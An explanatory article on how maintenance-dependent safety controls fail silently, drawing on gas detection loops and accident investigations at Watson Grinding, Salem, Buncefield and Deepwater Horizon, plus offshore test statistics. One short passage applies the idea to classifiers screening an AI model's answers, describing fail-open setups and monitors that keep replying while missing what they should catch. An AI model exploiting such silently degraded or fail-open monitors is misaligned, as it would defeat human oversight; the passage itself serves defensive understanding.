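# Silent failure of safety controls that depend on maintenance, in hazardous industries and in AI systems

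## What makes a safety control fail silently?

A safety control is a device, program or procedure meant to prevent a harmful event or limit its effects. Examples include gas detectors, relief valves, sprinklers and emergency shutdown systems, as well as the classifiers and monitors that run alongside AI models and check requests or behaviour for danger. Many of these controls protect only while someone maintains them, for example by cleaning a sensor, moving a valve that otherwise never moves, or checking that an alarm still reaches a person. If that upkeep lapses, the control can stop protecting while the rest of the system runs normally. A silent failure is a loss of protective function that normal operation does not reveal. Reliability engineers also call it a hidden failure or a dangerous undetected failure.

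Reliabilityweb, a maintenance trade site, gives the example of a boiler that normally runs below 180 pounds per square inch and has a safety valve that should open above 200. If the valve sticks shut, the boiler still makes steam as normal, and nobody has a reason to look at the valve until the pressure climbs past 200. A demand is an occasion when a control must act, such as this rise in pressure.

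*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), written at United Airlines for the US Department of Defense, called a function evident if the crew would notice its loss during normal duties, and hidden if they would not. The distinction depends on what the crew can observe, so the same part can be hidden on one aircraft and evident on another that has a warning light for it. On a fleet of Boeing 747s, during 51,400 operating hours in 1975, crews originated 66.1 percent of the failure reports made away from the maintenance base. Crews can notice a weak brake when they use it, but their normal duties would not reveal a dead fire extinguisher.

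### Passive and active controls

Controls differ in when they act. *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) describes the bow tie, a diagram that process plants use to map their hazards. The centre of the diagram marks the moment when control is lost, such as when petrol escapes from a tank. Preventive controls, such as a switch that stops the pump when the tank is nearly full, are on the left, between a threat and that moment. Controls that limit the damage, such as a containment wall around the tank, are on the right. A damage-limiting control is needed only after prevention has failed, so a very long time may pass before it is first needed.

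Controls also differ in what they need to work. The *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994) in the US Code of Federal Regulations define passive measures as design features that work without human, mechanical or other energy input, such as dikes and blast walls. Active measures, such as alarms and hydrocarbon sensors, need energy to detect a deviation and respond to it. Manton and colleagues divide an active control into elements that detect, decide and act, all of which must work. These elements can be a pressure sensor, a logic controller and an inlet valve, or an alarm and an operator who decides what it means and shuts the valve by hand.

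Passive hardware such as a wall needs no power or signal, and Manton and colleagues rank it as usually the strongest kind of barrier, but it still decays. Their examples of passive barriers include anti-corrosion paint, which eventually wears out, and they treat all barriers as degrading continuously, at different rates. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, which burned in December 2005, the containment walls were weak at the sealant between their concrete sections and around the pipes that ran through them. Burning petrol melted the sealant, and liquid flowed off the site and harmed a drinking-water aquifer. Fire caused that damage, not neglect, but sealant that had perished with age would have let liquid through in the same way, and a wall with bad joints can look much like a sound one.

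Active controls usually need more upkeep, because each element can decay in its own ways and most rely on outside supplies, such as power. Under the US rules as they stood in June 2026, plant operators had until 10 May 2027 to provide standby or backup power for the monitoring equipment that detects releases. Sensors also need calibration, valves need exercise, and the people who respond to alarms need training.

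### A gas-detection loop, part by part

One example is a control loop that shuts off a pipe carrying flammable gas into a building if the gas leaks. Its catalytic sensor burns gas on a small element heated to between 450 and 550 °C. The extra heat changes the element's electrical resistance, and a transmitter converts the change into a current. By a common convention, 4 milliamps means no gas and 20 means the top of the scale. A logic unit compares the reading with an alarm level, which engineers set at a fraction of the lower flammable limit (the concentration below which a mixture of gas and air will not explode). When the reading passes that level, the logic unit cuts the power to a small pilot valve. The pilot valve then vents the compressed air holding the main valve open, and a spring closes the main valve.

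Each part can fail in either of two directions:

| Part | Fault that stops production | Fault that only removes protection |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Drifts upward and reports gas in clean air | Loses sensitivity and reports clean air when there is gas |
| Logic unit | Loses power, so its output drops and the valve closes | Output sticks on, or a technician has set the alarm level too high |
| Valve | Air line leaks, and the spring closes the valve | Stem seizes, and the valve stays open whatever the spring does |

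A fault from the middle column always gets noticed because it stops the gas, and someone has to find out why before the gas flows again. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, calls these faults safe failures and the unwanted shutdowns they cause spurious trips. Faults that would keep the loop from acting on a demand are dangerous failures. Lundteigen (2019), of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, classifies faults by whether they keep the component from performing its safety function and, if they do, whether the automatic diagnostics found them. A fault that prevents the safety function and escapes the diagnostics stays hidden until the next test or activation.

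Safety controls can fail silently for ordinary reasons. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres* (2011), a reprint of the 2007 international standard on gas detectors, catalytic sensors can run for a few years if nothing poisons them badly, but they steadily drift and lose sensitivity. The poisons include silicones, which are found in waterproofing, adhesives and special greases. Someone who waterproofs a nearby wall could therefore disable a detector without touching it, while the element stays hot and the transmitter keeps sending a normal-looking 4 milliamps.

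An undamaged sensor can also miss gas. Nitrogen or carbon dioxide that displaces the air can reduce the reading to zero, since flammable gas needs oxygen to burn on the element. Steam can condense in the porous metal guard around the sensor and keep the gas out. In a very large leak, the gas concentration can be so far above the lower flammable limit that oxygen runs short, and the sensor may indicate a concentration below the limit. Instruments that comply with the standard must lock their display when the reading goes over range, but stand-alone sensors and older apparatus may lack this feature. In *Leak / gas detection*, HSE expects the safety reports of major-hazard sites to deal with a detector that fails in an undetected unsafe state, reading zero.

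### Why nobody notices

A failed gas detector usually changes nothing that anyone would notice, because there is almost never gas to detect, whereas a failed pump leaves a tank empty. The detector raises an alarm only if gas is present and the detector is working. The panel is just as quiet when there is a leak and the detector has failed as when there is no gas. A long run of quiet days is therefore weak evidence that the detector works, though people can easily find it reassuring.

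A control that runs constantly can still fail silently. Nowlan and Heap classify fire detection in an aircraft engine as a hidden function, even though the detector runs whenever the engine does, because the crew gets no sign if the sensing stops. The extinguisher's function is also hidden, because it sits idle until there is a fire. In the gas loop, the sensor resembles the fire detector and the shutdown valve resembles the extinguisher.

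A silent failure also does no harm by itself. Nowlan and Heap held that any failure with a direct effect on safety must, by definition, be evident. A hidden failure only raises the chance that no protection will be working when something else fails. Manton and colleagues make a similar point about a car whose brakes fail while it is parked in a garage, which causes no loss of control. Silent failures therefore produce no damage, incident report or complaint that would prompt a repair.

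Operations Engineer's *It's a dangerous gas* quotes a former service engineer who visited a building beside a car park, where the perceived risk was carbon monoxide poisoning. According to the calibration label, nobody had maintained the sensing equipment for five years. The site had called him only because one sensor had an obvious fault. It had gone open-circuit, meaning the electrical path through it had broken. Nobody on the site could tell whether the other sensors were working.

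Automatic self-tests find only some silent failures. According to ICS Schneider, an instrument vendor, an electronic self-test can find an open circuit or a power fault, but it cannot necessarily confirm that gas reaches the sensor's surface and still reacts there. Engineers therefore also run proof tests, which are periodic tests meant to reveal silent failures so that someone can repair them. For a gas sensor, the essential step is to expose it to a known concentration of gas and compare the reading with that concentration. ISHN's *Calibrating combustible gas sensors* (2004) calls this the only sure way to verify that the sensor will respond. HSE points out that the probability of a hidden fault keeps rising until a test or a demand on the control reveals whether there is one.

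A proof test reveals only some of the possible silent failures, and the share it reveals is called its test coverage. HSE has found that tests in industry sometimes fall short for practical reasons. Firing a canister of explosion-suppression powder uses it up, and some tests would expose workers to pressure or toxic material. Other tests check the wrong thing. HSE's *Failure to detect dangerous gas/vapour due to incorrect specification of sample tube* describes a detector that drew its samples through an unsuitable tube. Some substances stick to some tube materials before they reach the sensor. The same detector and tube responded in less than five seconds to methane, the usual calibration gas for that instrument, according to HSENI, the regulator for Northern Ireland. A technician who checked the detector with methane would therefore have found nothing wrong.

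### Fail-safe design

A fail-safe design brings the hazardous activity to a safe state if the control is lost. In the gas loop, for example, compressed air holds the valve open against a spring. If the air supply fails, the power fails or a digger cuts the cable, the spring closes the valve and the gas stops. The 4-milliamp convention similarly protects against loss of the signal. Because clean air is signalled by 4 milliamps rather than zero, a logic unit can treat the zero current from a broken wire as a fault and shut the valve.

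These designs turn some silent failures into spurious trips. They cover the loss of something the loop needs to keep the gas flowing, such as power, air or signal. They do not cover a valve stuck open or a poisoned sensor. After years in one position, a valve stem can seize with corrosion or deposits, and the spring then cannot close the valve. When a sensor is poisoned, power, air and signal are all still present, so nothing trips. Fail-safe design also causes lost production, which affects the people who can defeat it. The service engineer in *Operations Engineer* had seen reset buttons taped down to stop gas detectors from repeatedly going into alarm and annoying the operators.

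The safe state depends on the hazard. A fuel valve should close on loss of power, while a valve that supplies cooling water may need to open. In software, a safeguard fails closed if its failure stops the activity it checks, and fails open if the activity continues. If a classifier that screens an AI model's answers stops responding, a system that fails closed withholds the answers, and users complain within minutes. A system that fails open releases the answers unscreened, and the service appears to work normally. Neither setting helps when the classifier still replies on time but no longer catches what it should, much as a failed detector can keep reading zero.

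### Unknown faults, neglected faults and bypasses

Accident accounts often record that a control "was not working". This can mean that nobody knew of the fault, that someone knew but nobody repaired it, or that someone had switched the control off on purpose. The loss of protection may be the same in each case, but the remedies are very different.

An unknown fault is a silent failure in the strict sense, and only a test, better instrumentation or a real demand on the control will reveal it. More testing does not help when a fault is known but nobody repairs it, because what is missing is the money, the spare part or the authority to stop work. Manton and colleagues recount that at the Caribbean Petroleum tank terminal, where a fire similar to Buncefield's broke out in October 2009, the level gauges failed frequently and their connections to the control room did not work. Staff almost certainly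 knew about such frequent faults.

A bypass is the deliberate disabling of a control, whether temporary or lasting, and there can be a good reason for it. *Process Safety for Engineers* describes an offshore platform whose crew had isolated the automatic seawater deluge to protect divers working near the underwater inlets of the fire pumps. The deluge then could not put out a fire, so the measure that protected the divers had endangered everyone on the platform. Managing a bypass means deciding who may approve it, what protects people in the meantime, and when it ends. When someone disables a control by taping down a button, none of this is decided, and the next shift may not notice the tape.

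Some plants colour their bow-tie diagrams to show the state of each safety control, or barrier. In the scheme Manton and colleagues describe, red marks a barrier that is unavailable or badly degraded, black can mark one that is deactivated for the long term, and white marks one that nobody has assessed. The diagram can show known faults and authorised bypasses, but a barrier that has failed silently most likely appears green, as available and working to design.

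A fitter may know that a detector is dead while the control-room operator who relies on it does not. A deliberate, temporary removal can also turn into a fault that normal operation does not reveal. Some months before the fire at Buncefield, technicians took a switch out of service for maintenance. The switch should have stopped a tank from overfilling, but they did not return it to service correctly, and it was in effect set to act on a low level in the tank instead of a high one.

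## What happened when protective systems were not working on the day?

### Watson Grinding, Houston, 2020

Watson Grinding and Manufacturing, a company of about 130 people in Houston, Texas, had a gas-detection loop much like the one described above. On the night of 23 January 2020 a hose came loose, and propylene, a flammable gas, began to fill one of its buildings. No alarm sounded and no valve closed, because the company had disconnected the detectors from their controller years earlier. The explosion the next morning killed three people. The official account is *Fatal Propylene Release and Explosion at Watson Grinding* (2023), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate or fine companies.

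The company sprayed protective coatings onto metal parts such as valves. In most of its coating booths, a spray gun burned propylene with oxygen and blew metal or ceramic powder onto the part at high speed. In October 2008 propylene leaked in one booth and exploded, injuring two workers and badly damaging the building. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, cited the company over welding hoses and joints that nobody had inspected for leaks and wear. The company built a new coating building in 2009 and in 2010 installed a detection system meant to prevent a repeat.

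Six of the eight booths that used propylene had a detector on the wall. When a detector sensed a preset level of flammable gas, it signaled a programmable logic controller, a type of industrial computer. The controller sounded alarms, started the booth's exhaust fan if it was not already running, and closed two valves, one in the booth and one outdoors at the propylene storage tank. The audible alarm alternated a siren with a spoken instruction to evacuate.

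The CSB found that the company had disabled these functions several years before the explosion by disconnecting the system from the controller. Contractors who came to calibrate the gas sensors warned in writing in 2013, 2016 and 2019 that the detectors were not connected to the controller. In 2016, the system's designer came to repair a robot arm and found the gas detection dismantled. The designer recommended an assessment of all the booths, but the company did not carry it out. That year the company hired another firm to improve the coating process, but the firm did not draw up plans of the detection system or reconnect it. Two weeks before the explosion, managers discussed the need to fix the disconnected detectors.

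If the detectors stayed disconnected from the first warning onwards, the company went without automatic gas shutoff for at least six of the ten years after it installed the system. The booths ran normally throughout, so the failure was silent to anyone who did not know the detectors were disconnected, but the managers did know. The fault began as a bypass, was then neglected, and by 2020 still had not been repaired.

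### Why calibrating the sensors was not enough

Calibrating a sensor with a known concentration of gas checks the sensing element and its electronics, but not the connection to the controller, the controller's program, the alarms, the fan or the valves. At Watson Grinding, a detector could have passed calibration while its signal reached no other equipment. The contractors found the disconnection by noticing how the equipment was set up.

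In a functional test of the whole loop, the tester applies gas to the sensor and checks that the siren sounds, the fan starts, and the valve at the storage tank closes and stops the flow. The test interrupts production, whereas calibration need not. Watson Grinding had no programme for such tests. The CSB advises companies to test that the whole system works as well as calibrating its sensors, and to inspect for dismantled or bypassed parts.

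The CSB judges that a working system would have raised the alarm, started the fan and shut off the tank, and that this would likely have prevented a dangerous build-up of gas. The coating building was locked overnight with nobody inside, so the fan and valves would have mattered more than the siren. The judgement assumes that the sensor, fan and valves would have worked once reconnected, and the company had no tests that could have confirmed this.

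### The leak and the explosion

Other protections had lapsed. The company had replaced part of Booth 4's original rigid copper tubing with a rubber welding hose. The hose was a grade made for acetylene and oxygen, and the oils in propylene can dry it out and crack it. Booth operators crimped the hoses onto their fittings themselves, without a written procedure or formal training. The hose that failed was degraded and poorly crimped.

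After the rebuild, the company's practice was to isolate the storage tank at the end of every working day. Over time, the supervisor began closing the manual valve only when nobody planned to work for at least 24 hours, because leaving it open made the morning start quicker. On 23 January he left it open. The operators checked for leaks with soapy water, but they did this at the start of the day, so they could not catch a leak that began overnight.

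The only remaining warning was the smell of the gas. The propylene had no added odorant, though it has a natural odour that some of the staff could recognise. At about 3:55 a.m. a maintenance technician arrived at the company gym and noticed the smell. He and a colleague walked to the coating building, where they heard a loud hissing from behind Booth 4. They returned to the gym, and the technician texted the coating supervisor at 4:04 and phoned the plant manager at 4:07. Neither the supervisor nor the manager told him to evacuate. The emergency plan did not cover propylene leaks, and the company had not trained its staff to respond to one.

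At 4:19 the supervisor texted the booth operators that there might be a leak and not to start up yet. One operator arrived at about 4:23 and went into the building, where he probably switched on the lights. The electrical equipment in that part of the building was not designed for a flammable atmosphere, and the gas exploded. The operator and the technician died, and a neighbour died two weeks later from injuries suffered in his house. The CSB estimates that 2,600 pounds of propylene escaped. The explosion affected more than 450 buildings and other structures, and the company filed for bankruptcy within two weeks.

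### Why federal process-safety rules did not apply

Two US federal rules require sites with large amounts of hazardous chemicals to manage process safety, which includes keeping safety equipment in working order. They are OSHA's Process Safety Management standard and the Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program rule, which defines passive and active measures. Both apply to propylene from 10,000 pounds, but the tank at Watson Grinding could hold only about 8,600.

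Both rules also exempt flammable substances that a site uses as fuel, and Watson Grinding burned its propylene as fuel, so a larger tank would probably not have brought the company under either rule. The exemption has little to do with the danger, since propylene explodes the same way whether it leaks from a fuel line or a chemical reactor.

The company still had obligations outside the main process-safety rules. Under US law every employer has a general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously harm employees, and OSHA cited Watson Grinding under this duty after both explosions. The 2020 citation covered the build-up of gas, the leaking equipment and the open tank valve, but did not mention the disconnected detectors. Safety standards for industrial robots also applied because robots did some of the spraying, and the CSB notes that these standards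 required a risk assessment and functional testing of safeguards.

### Salem, 1983

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, by contrast, the plant's own records contained evidence of the fault, but nobody recognised it. The control was a pair of circuit breakers. While both are closed, they supply the electricity that holds the control rods above the reactor core. If either one opens, the rods should drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction, which engineers call a reactor trip or scram.

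On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 was starting up and had reached 20 percent power when the protection system sent an automatic trip signal. Neither breaker opened. Operators also tripped the reactor by hand, which worked. According to a later analysis by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the plant's investigation focused on why the operators had needed to trip the reactor and did not reveal that both breakers had failed to respond to the automatic signal. *Fission Stories #106*, a retelling by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that control-room indications and computer data showed the failure, but workers did not realise it and restarted the plant.

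On 25 February, with the reactor at 12 percent power, low water in a steam generator triggered another automatic trip signal. Both breakers again stayed closed. Operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later, and it shut down safely. According to the NRC's evaluation before the restart, nobody had realised until then that the same thing had happened three days earlier.

A demand on a control usually reveals a hidden fault, but the first event at Salem did not, because a command other than the automatic signal opened the breakers and shut down the reactor. A reviewer who looked only at the outcome would have seen a success. To find the fault, the reviewer had to compare the time of the automatic signal with the time the breakers opened, and check which command had opened them.

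The fault was in each breaker's undervoltage trip attachment, a small device that receives the automatic signal and releases a latch to open the breaker. The NRC found that the latch mechanism had stuck in both breakers during both events. The NRC's *Issue 75*, an entry in its file of safety questions that affect many plants, attributes this to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The breakers were unreliable for at least the three days between the two events, and the problem had probably been developing for much longer, since wear builds up gradually.

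It was also a common-cause failure, in which one cause disabled several controls that were supposed to be independent. A second breaker protects against a random fault in the first, but gives much less protection if the same neglect has worn out both latches.

No one was hurt at Salem. The NRC fined the plant's owners $850,000. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes this as the NRC's largest fine up to then and argues that the failure could have caused a very serious accident at full power. In July 1983 the NRC sent *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) to every operator of a US power reactor. (ATWS, or anticipated transient without scram, means a foreseeable disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip automatically.) One of the two main improvements to the trip system was to have the automatic signal also operate a second device on the breaker,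 the shunt trip attachment, so that a trip no longer depended on one latch.

The NRC's advisers doubted whether new hardware was the right fix. The agency's task force had blamed poor maintenance and management, yet one of its main fixes was to add a second, different shutdown system to Westinghouse reactors. According to the NRC's record of a meeting on the findings, an adviser, W. Kerr, asked how this fix matched the problem. His question was fair, because a second system of a different design guards against a stuck latch but can also decay if poorly maintained.

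### Buncefield, 2005

The fuel depot at Buncefield had two separate controls to prevent a tank from overfilling. One failed openly and repeatedly, and the other failed silently. HSE and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulated major accident hazards as the Competent Authority, published the official account, *Buncefield*, in 2011 after the criminal cases had ended.

Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres. Petrol began flowing into it through a pipeline at 6:50 p.m. on Saturday 10 December 2005. An automatic gauge measured the level and displayed it in the control room. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and the display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. Three alarms should have sounded at successively higher levels, but none could because all three took their reading from the stuck gauge.

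The second control was an independent high-level switch near the top of the tank. It should have sounded an alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it did not respond either. By 5:37 a.m. petrol was spilling from the vents in the roof, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then, more than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The explosion and fire injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the industrial estate next door was fairly quiet.

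The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never found out why it stuck. Staff logged only some of these faults, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

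The failure of the switch was harder to see, and was caused by the way people tested it. In normal use, the tank's floating lid rose with the petrol and lifted a weight hanging from the switch. This moved a magnet, which triggered the alarm and the shutdown. The switch also had a lever so that technicians could test it without filling the tank. Raising the lever moved the magnet just as a rising lid would. After the test, the technician had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there.

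The lever could also go below the horizontal, to a position for detecting low levels, because the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, sold the same switch for that use. On a switch meant to detect a high level, the lower position served no purpose and disabled the device. Without a padlock, a technician could leave the lever there by mistake, or it could drop there by itself. The Competent Authority concluded that Motherwell's staff had apparently taken the padlock for an anti-tamper device and had installed the switch without it. TAV had not told them what the padlock was for, and none of the depot's staff knew either.

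The periodic test therefore gave a correct result but could leave the switch disabled afterwards. More frequent tests of the same kind would have created more chances to leave the lever in the wrong place. The new switch had been on the tank without a padlock since 1 July 2004, so it was exposed to this fault for over 17 months. The Competent Authority describes the switch as frequently inoperable but does not say when it last worked. The depot had also tolerated missing protection before. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 did not work, but they kept using the tank for almost three months until the replacement arrived. Another busy petrol tank had gone at least nine months without a working switch.

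The unreliable gauge and the disabled switch made each other's effects worse, because each fault left the depot more dependent on the other device. Another silent failure was in the control room, where the screen showed a red emergency button that should have closed the valves at the side of every tank. Nobody had ever connected it. Some supervisors did not know this, and Motherwell had never tested the button.

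A test of the switch could have caught the fault if the technician had put the lever back and then lifted the weight itself. Later versions of the gauge software could compare the level reading with the filling data and raise an alarm if the level did not rise when the tank was supposed to be filling. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal, so the switch no longer depends on anyone remembering to fit a padlock. The courts convicted five companies, and HSE's *Buncefield response* puts their combined fines and costs at almost £10 million.

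### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig owned by Transocean and working for BP at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Its last physical protection against an uncontrolled flow of oil and gas was the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves and blades on the seabed. On 20 April 2010 the cement at the bottom of the well did not hold, and oil and gas reached the rig and exploded. Eleven people died and 17 were injured. The CSB's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) is largely about why the blowout preventer did not seal the well.

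One of its emergency controls was the deadman system, which should act automatically if an accident cuts the rig off from the seabed. It activates only when three things are lost together: electrical power and communication from the rig, communication between the two control pods, and hydraulic pressure. It then closes the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that should cut through the drillpipe and seal the well.

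The two pods, blue and yellow, were duplicates. Each held two computers, a 9-volt battery for each computer, and a 27-volt battery to power the valves. Any one of the four computers should have been able to complete the sequence. After the accident, investigators found serious faults in both pods.

Some wires in the blue pod were missing, broken, disconnected or in the wrong place. The CSB believes that this made it falsely appear that the pod had lost power and communication from the rig. The pod then drew on its 27-volt battery while monitoring for a loss of hydraulic pressure, and the battery ran down before the day of the accident. Without the battery, the blue pod could not open its valves.

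The yellow pod had a fault in the valve that starts closing the blind shear ram. This valve has two coils of wire, either of which can open it if the other fails. Someone had wired the coils so that their magnetic fields opposed each other. When both had power, the fields cancelled and the valve normally stayed shut. The CSB concludes that one of the 9-volt batteries was probably too weak to run its computer in the cold at the seabed. Only one coil then received power, and the valve opened. WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling report says* describes this as two failures that cancelled each other out by chance.

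An engineer who replaced the weak battery without finding the wiring fault would probably have stopped the yellow pod from working. The blue pod was already dead, so the deadman system would then have had no working pod.

These faults were also hard to find by testing. After the accident, investigators ran the deadman sequence on the yellow pod three times, and the blind shear ram closed every time. It closed slowly on the first run because, according to the CSB, the valve opened only when the weak battery died during the test. A test that checked only whether the ram closed would have passed a pod with two faults. Testing the coils one at a time would not have helped, because the valve worked with either coil alone and the fault appears when good batteries power both together. The battery's failure was also easy to miss, because its voltage could recover when nothing was drawing current.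 Investigators had to test it under a realistic load to establish that it had failed.

BP and Transocean inspected the blowout preventer and ran weekly function tests of the parts used in daily drilling, but these did not exercise the emergency systems enough to expose the faults. At the time, neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required a test of the deadman system. The wiring faults could not have passed the manufacturer's factory acceptance tests, according to the CSB, and the emergency systems were already deficient before the preventer went down to the Macondo well. Nobody has established when the wiring faults arose. Rules introduced after the accident call for function tests of deadman systems, but the CSB warns that these tests could still miss similar faults.

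### Where investigators disagree about Deepwater Horizon

The CSB believes that the deadman system did fire on 20 April, through the yellow pod, but that the ram failed to seal the well because the drillpipe was off centre and part of it lay outside the blades. The ram squeezed and punctured the pipe without cutting through it, and the well began to flow again minutes after the crew had stopped it with another part of the preventer. On this account, the silent faults removed the system's redundancy but did not determine the outcome that night.

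Earlier investigations by BP, Transocean, the offshore regulator, the National Academy of Engineering and a presidential commission discussed whether the deadman system worked but left the question open. Most of them published before the testing was complete. The blades could instead have closed on 22 April, when underwater robots triggered a separate system that also operates the ram. Video evidence supports this second activation, and the CSB accepts that it took place, but thinks it more likely that the blades had already closed on the 20th.

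Part of the disagreement comes from a mistake in the first round of laboratory tests. Det Norske Veritas, which ran the tests, believed that a switch on its test equipment selected whether one coil or both received power. A second, court-ordered round showed that the equipment did the reverse. Some published reports relied on this misreading when they concluded that the valve opened with both coils powered. The CSB wired a similar valve in the same faulty way and found that it stayed shut with both coils powered, then opened when one lost power.

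Transocean argued that the blue pod had worked on 20 April and that its battery ran down only afterwards, but the CSB rejects this.

The reason the drillpipe was out of line is also disputed. One theory is that the weight of pipe and equipment above pushed it out of line after the explosion. The CSB thinks this unlikely but cannot rule it out, and it did not get the performance data it had requested from BP and from Cameron, the manufacturer. Its own explanation is effective compression. When the crew closed the well, the pressure inside the drillpipe rose far above the pressure outside. No pipe is perfectly straight, and the pressure inside pushes harder on the longer, outer side of any slight curve, which bends the pipe further. A Transocean contractor had suggested this mechanism, but Transocean did not adopt it in its report.

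The disagreement affects what we can learn about maintenance from the accident. If the deadman system did not work on the 20th, as some earlier theories allow, the wiring and battery faults may have helped to cause the spill. If the CSB is right, the faults were a serious danger that was offset by luck. Repairing the wiring would not have fixed another weakness. For every drilling operation at the well except on 20 April, the crew had used pipe too thick for the blind shear ram to cut reliably.

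### The faults and the tests that would have exposed them

Each test in this table is based on how the control failed. People already knew about the faults at Watson Grinding and in the Buncefield gauge, so a test would have confirmed those faults but not repaired them.

| Accident and control | Type of fault | Test that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Watson Grinding: gas detection and shutoff | Bypass that managers knew about and left in place | Apply gas at the detector and check that the alarm sounds, the fan starts and the tank valve closes |
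| Salem: reactor trip breakers | Unknown fault: wear in both breakers from the same poor maintenance | Trip each breaker through its undervoltage attachment alone, and after every real trip check which command opened it |
| Buncefield: level gauge | Known, recurring fault whose cause nobody found | Compare the displayed level with the amount of fuel flowing in |
| Buncefield: high-level switch | Unknown fault: a test lever with no padlock could disable the switch | Return the lever to its normal position, then lift the weight itself |
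| Deepwater Horizon: blue pod | Unknown fault: bad wiring that drained a battery | Check the wiring against the drawings, and test the battery under a realistic load |
| Deepwater Horizon: yellow pod | Two unknown faults: opposed coils and a weak battery | Test each battery under a realistic load, then power both coils together |

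## Why do lapses in upkeep happen and persist?

Investigators examined the controls at Watson Grinding, Salem, Buncefield and the Macondo well because something had gone wrong there. We cannot estimate from their reports how many similar controls are out of order at sites where nothing has happened. Routine tests provide better evidence of how common such faults are, and the Norwegian offshore industry has reported its test results for more than twenty years.

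### How often safety equipment fails its tests

Oil companies working off Norway periodically test their safety equipment and report the results to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), which publishes them in a yearly series called RNNP. The counts in the newest edition, *Risikonivå i norsk petroleumsvirksomhet* (2026), add up to about 95,000 tests of ten kinds of equipment on production installations in 2025. The equipment failed 644 of these tests, or about one in 150. The table gives the results for eight of the ten kinds.

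| Equipment | Tests | Failures | Share of all tests failed | Average share per installation | Industry norm | Installations above the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 33,004 | 42 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 3 of 73 |
| Gas detectors | 17,386 | 51 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 10 of 73 |
| Riser shutdown valves (close the pipes between seabed and platform) | 1,316 | 10 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1% | 9 of 70 |
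| Deluge valves (release firewater) | 1,940 | 22 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1% | 12 of 73 |
| Blowdown valves (vent gas to relieve pressure) | 3,279 | 36 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1% | 20 of 65 |
| Downhole safety valves (close a well below the seabed) | 7,316 | 205 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2% | 26 of 85 |
| Pressure relief valves | 5,028 | 111 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 4% | 14 of 71 |
| Fire pumps (start on command) | 5,069 | 21 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 8 of 61 |

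The industry, not the regulator, sets the norms, which the English summary of Havtil (2026) calls the industry's self-defined requirements. Whether the industry meets them can depend on how the average is calculated. Downhole safety valves failed 2.8 percent of all tests, which is above the norm, but the average failure rate per installation was 1.9 percent, just within it.

The share of tests failed differs greatly between installations, partly by chance. An installation with riser shutdown valves tested them 19 times on average in 2025, so a single failure would put it at about 5 percent, five times the norm. One bad year is therefore weak evidence of a lasting problem. Of the ten installations above the norm for gas detectors in 2025, eight were within it on their average since 2005. High failure shares are more persistent for blowdown valves, with 43 installations above the norm on their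 long-run average. Some operators also do worse than others. Three exceeded the norm for deluge valves in both 2024 and 2025, and one of them had a failure share of 5.8 percent in 2025.

A low share of failures can also result from how people test. Havtil notes that if faults arise at a constant rate, an operator who tests more often will find a smaller share of the equipment failed each time. The share also depends on the test method. On mobile rigs, the share of watertight doors that failed rose steeply in 2025 because some rigs had adopted a more accurate way to check them, so the doors were probably no worse than the year before.

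Test figures for gas detectors can be hard to interpret. Operators reported 32,072 tests in 2006 and 17,386 in 2025, and they attribute some of the recent decline to changes in test intervals. Longer intervals give faults more time to build up, yet the share of failed tests fell from 0.64 to 0.29 percent. Either better detectors or less thorough tests would explain this.

### What inspectors found on British platforms

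Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected the upkeep of safety-critical equipment in British waters under Key Programme 3 (KP3). In *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*, Powell (2008), then head of HSE's Offshore Division, describes a sample of nearly 100 installations run by 33 companies. According to Offshore Technology, the sample was 40 percent of the roughly 250 platforms on the UK continental shelf.

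According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, teams of three inspectors rated each topic green for compliance, amber for an isolated failure, red for a major failing, or white if they had no evidence. A 2009 article in the safety trade magazine SHP, *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry*, reports that the plant was in poor physical condition at more than half of the sites and that inspectors found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance.

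These ratings are not comparable to the Norwegian figures, which are failure rates. Rust or fresh paint on a platform does not show whether its gas detectors work. But KP3 also examined how companies tested, and Powell reports that they did too few tests of whole loops, from the sensor to the valve, the kind of test that Watson Grinding lacked.

SHP reports that HSE's follow-up review in 2009 found that companies had dealt with every red rating. But inspectors later found many of the same problems. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that HSE inspectors identified 1,083 offshore compliance issues in 2022, up from 757 in 2021, and that 158 of the 2022 issues concerned maintenance. *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (Moore, 2025), a training company's summary of HSE's figures for 2024, gives 616 issues across 102 installations. The fall since 2022 may not be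 an improvement, because the counts also depend on how many sites inspectors visit and which topics they choose.

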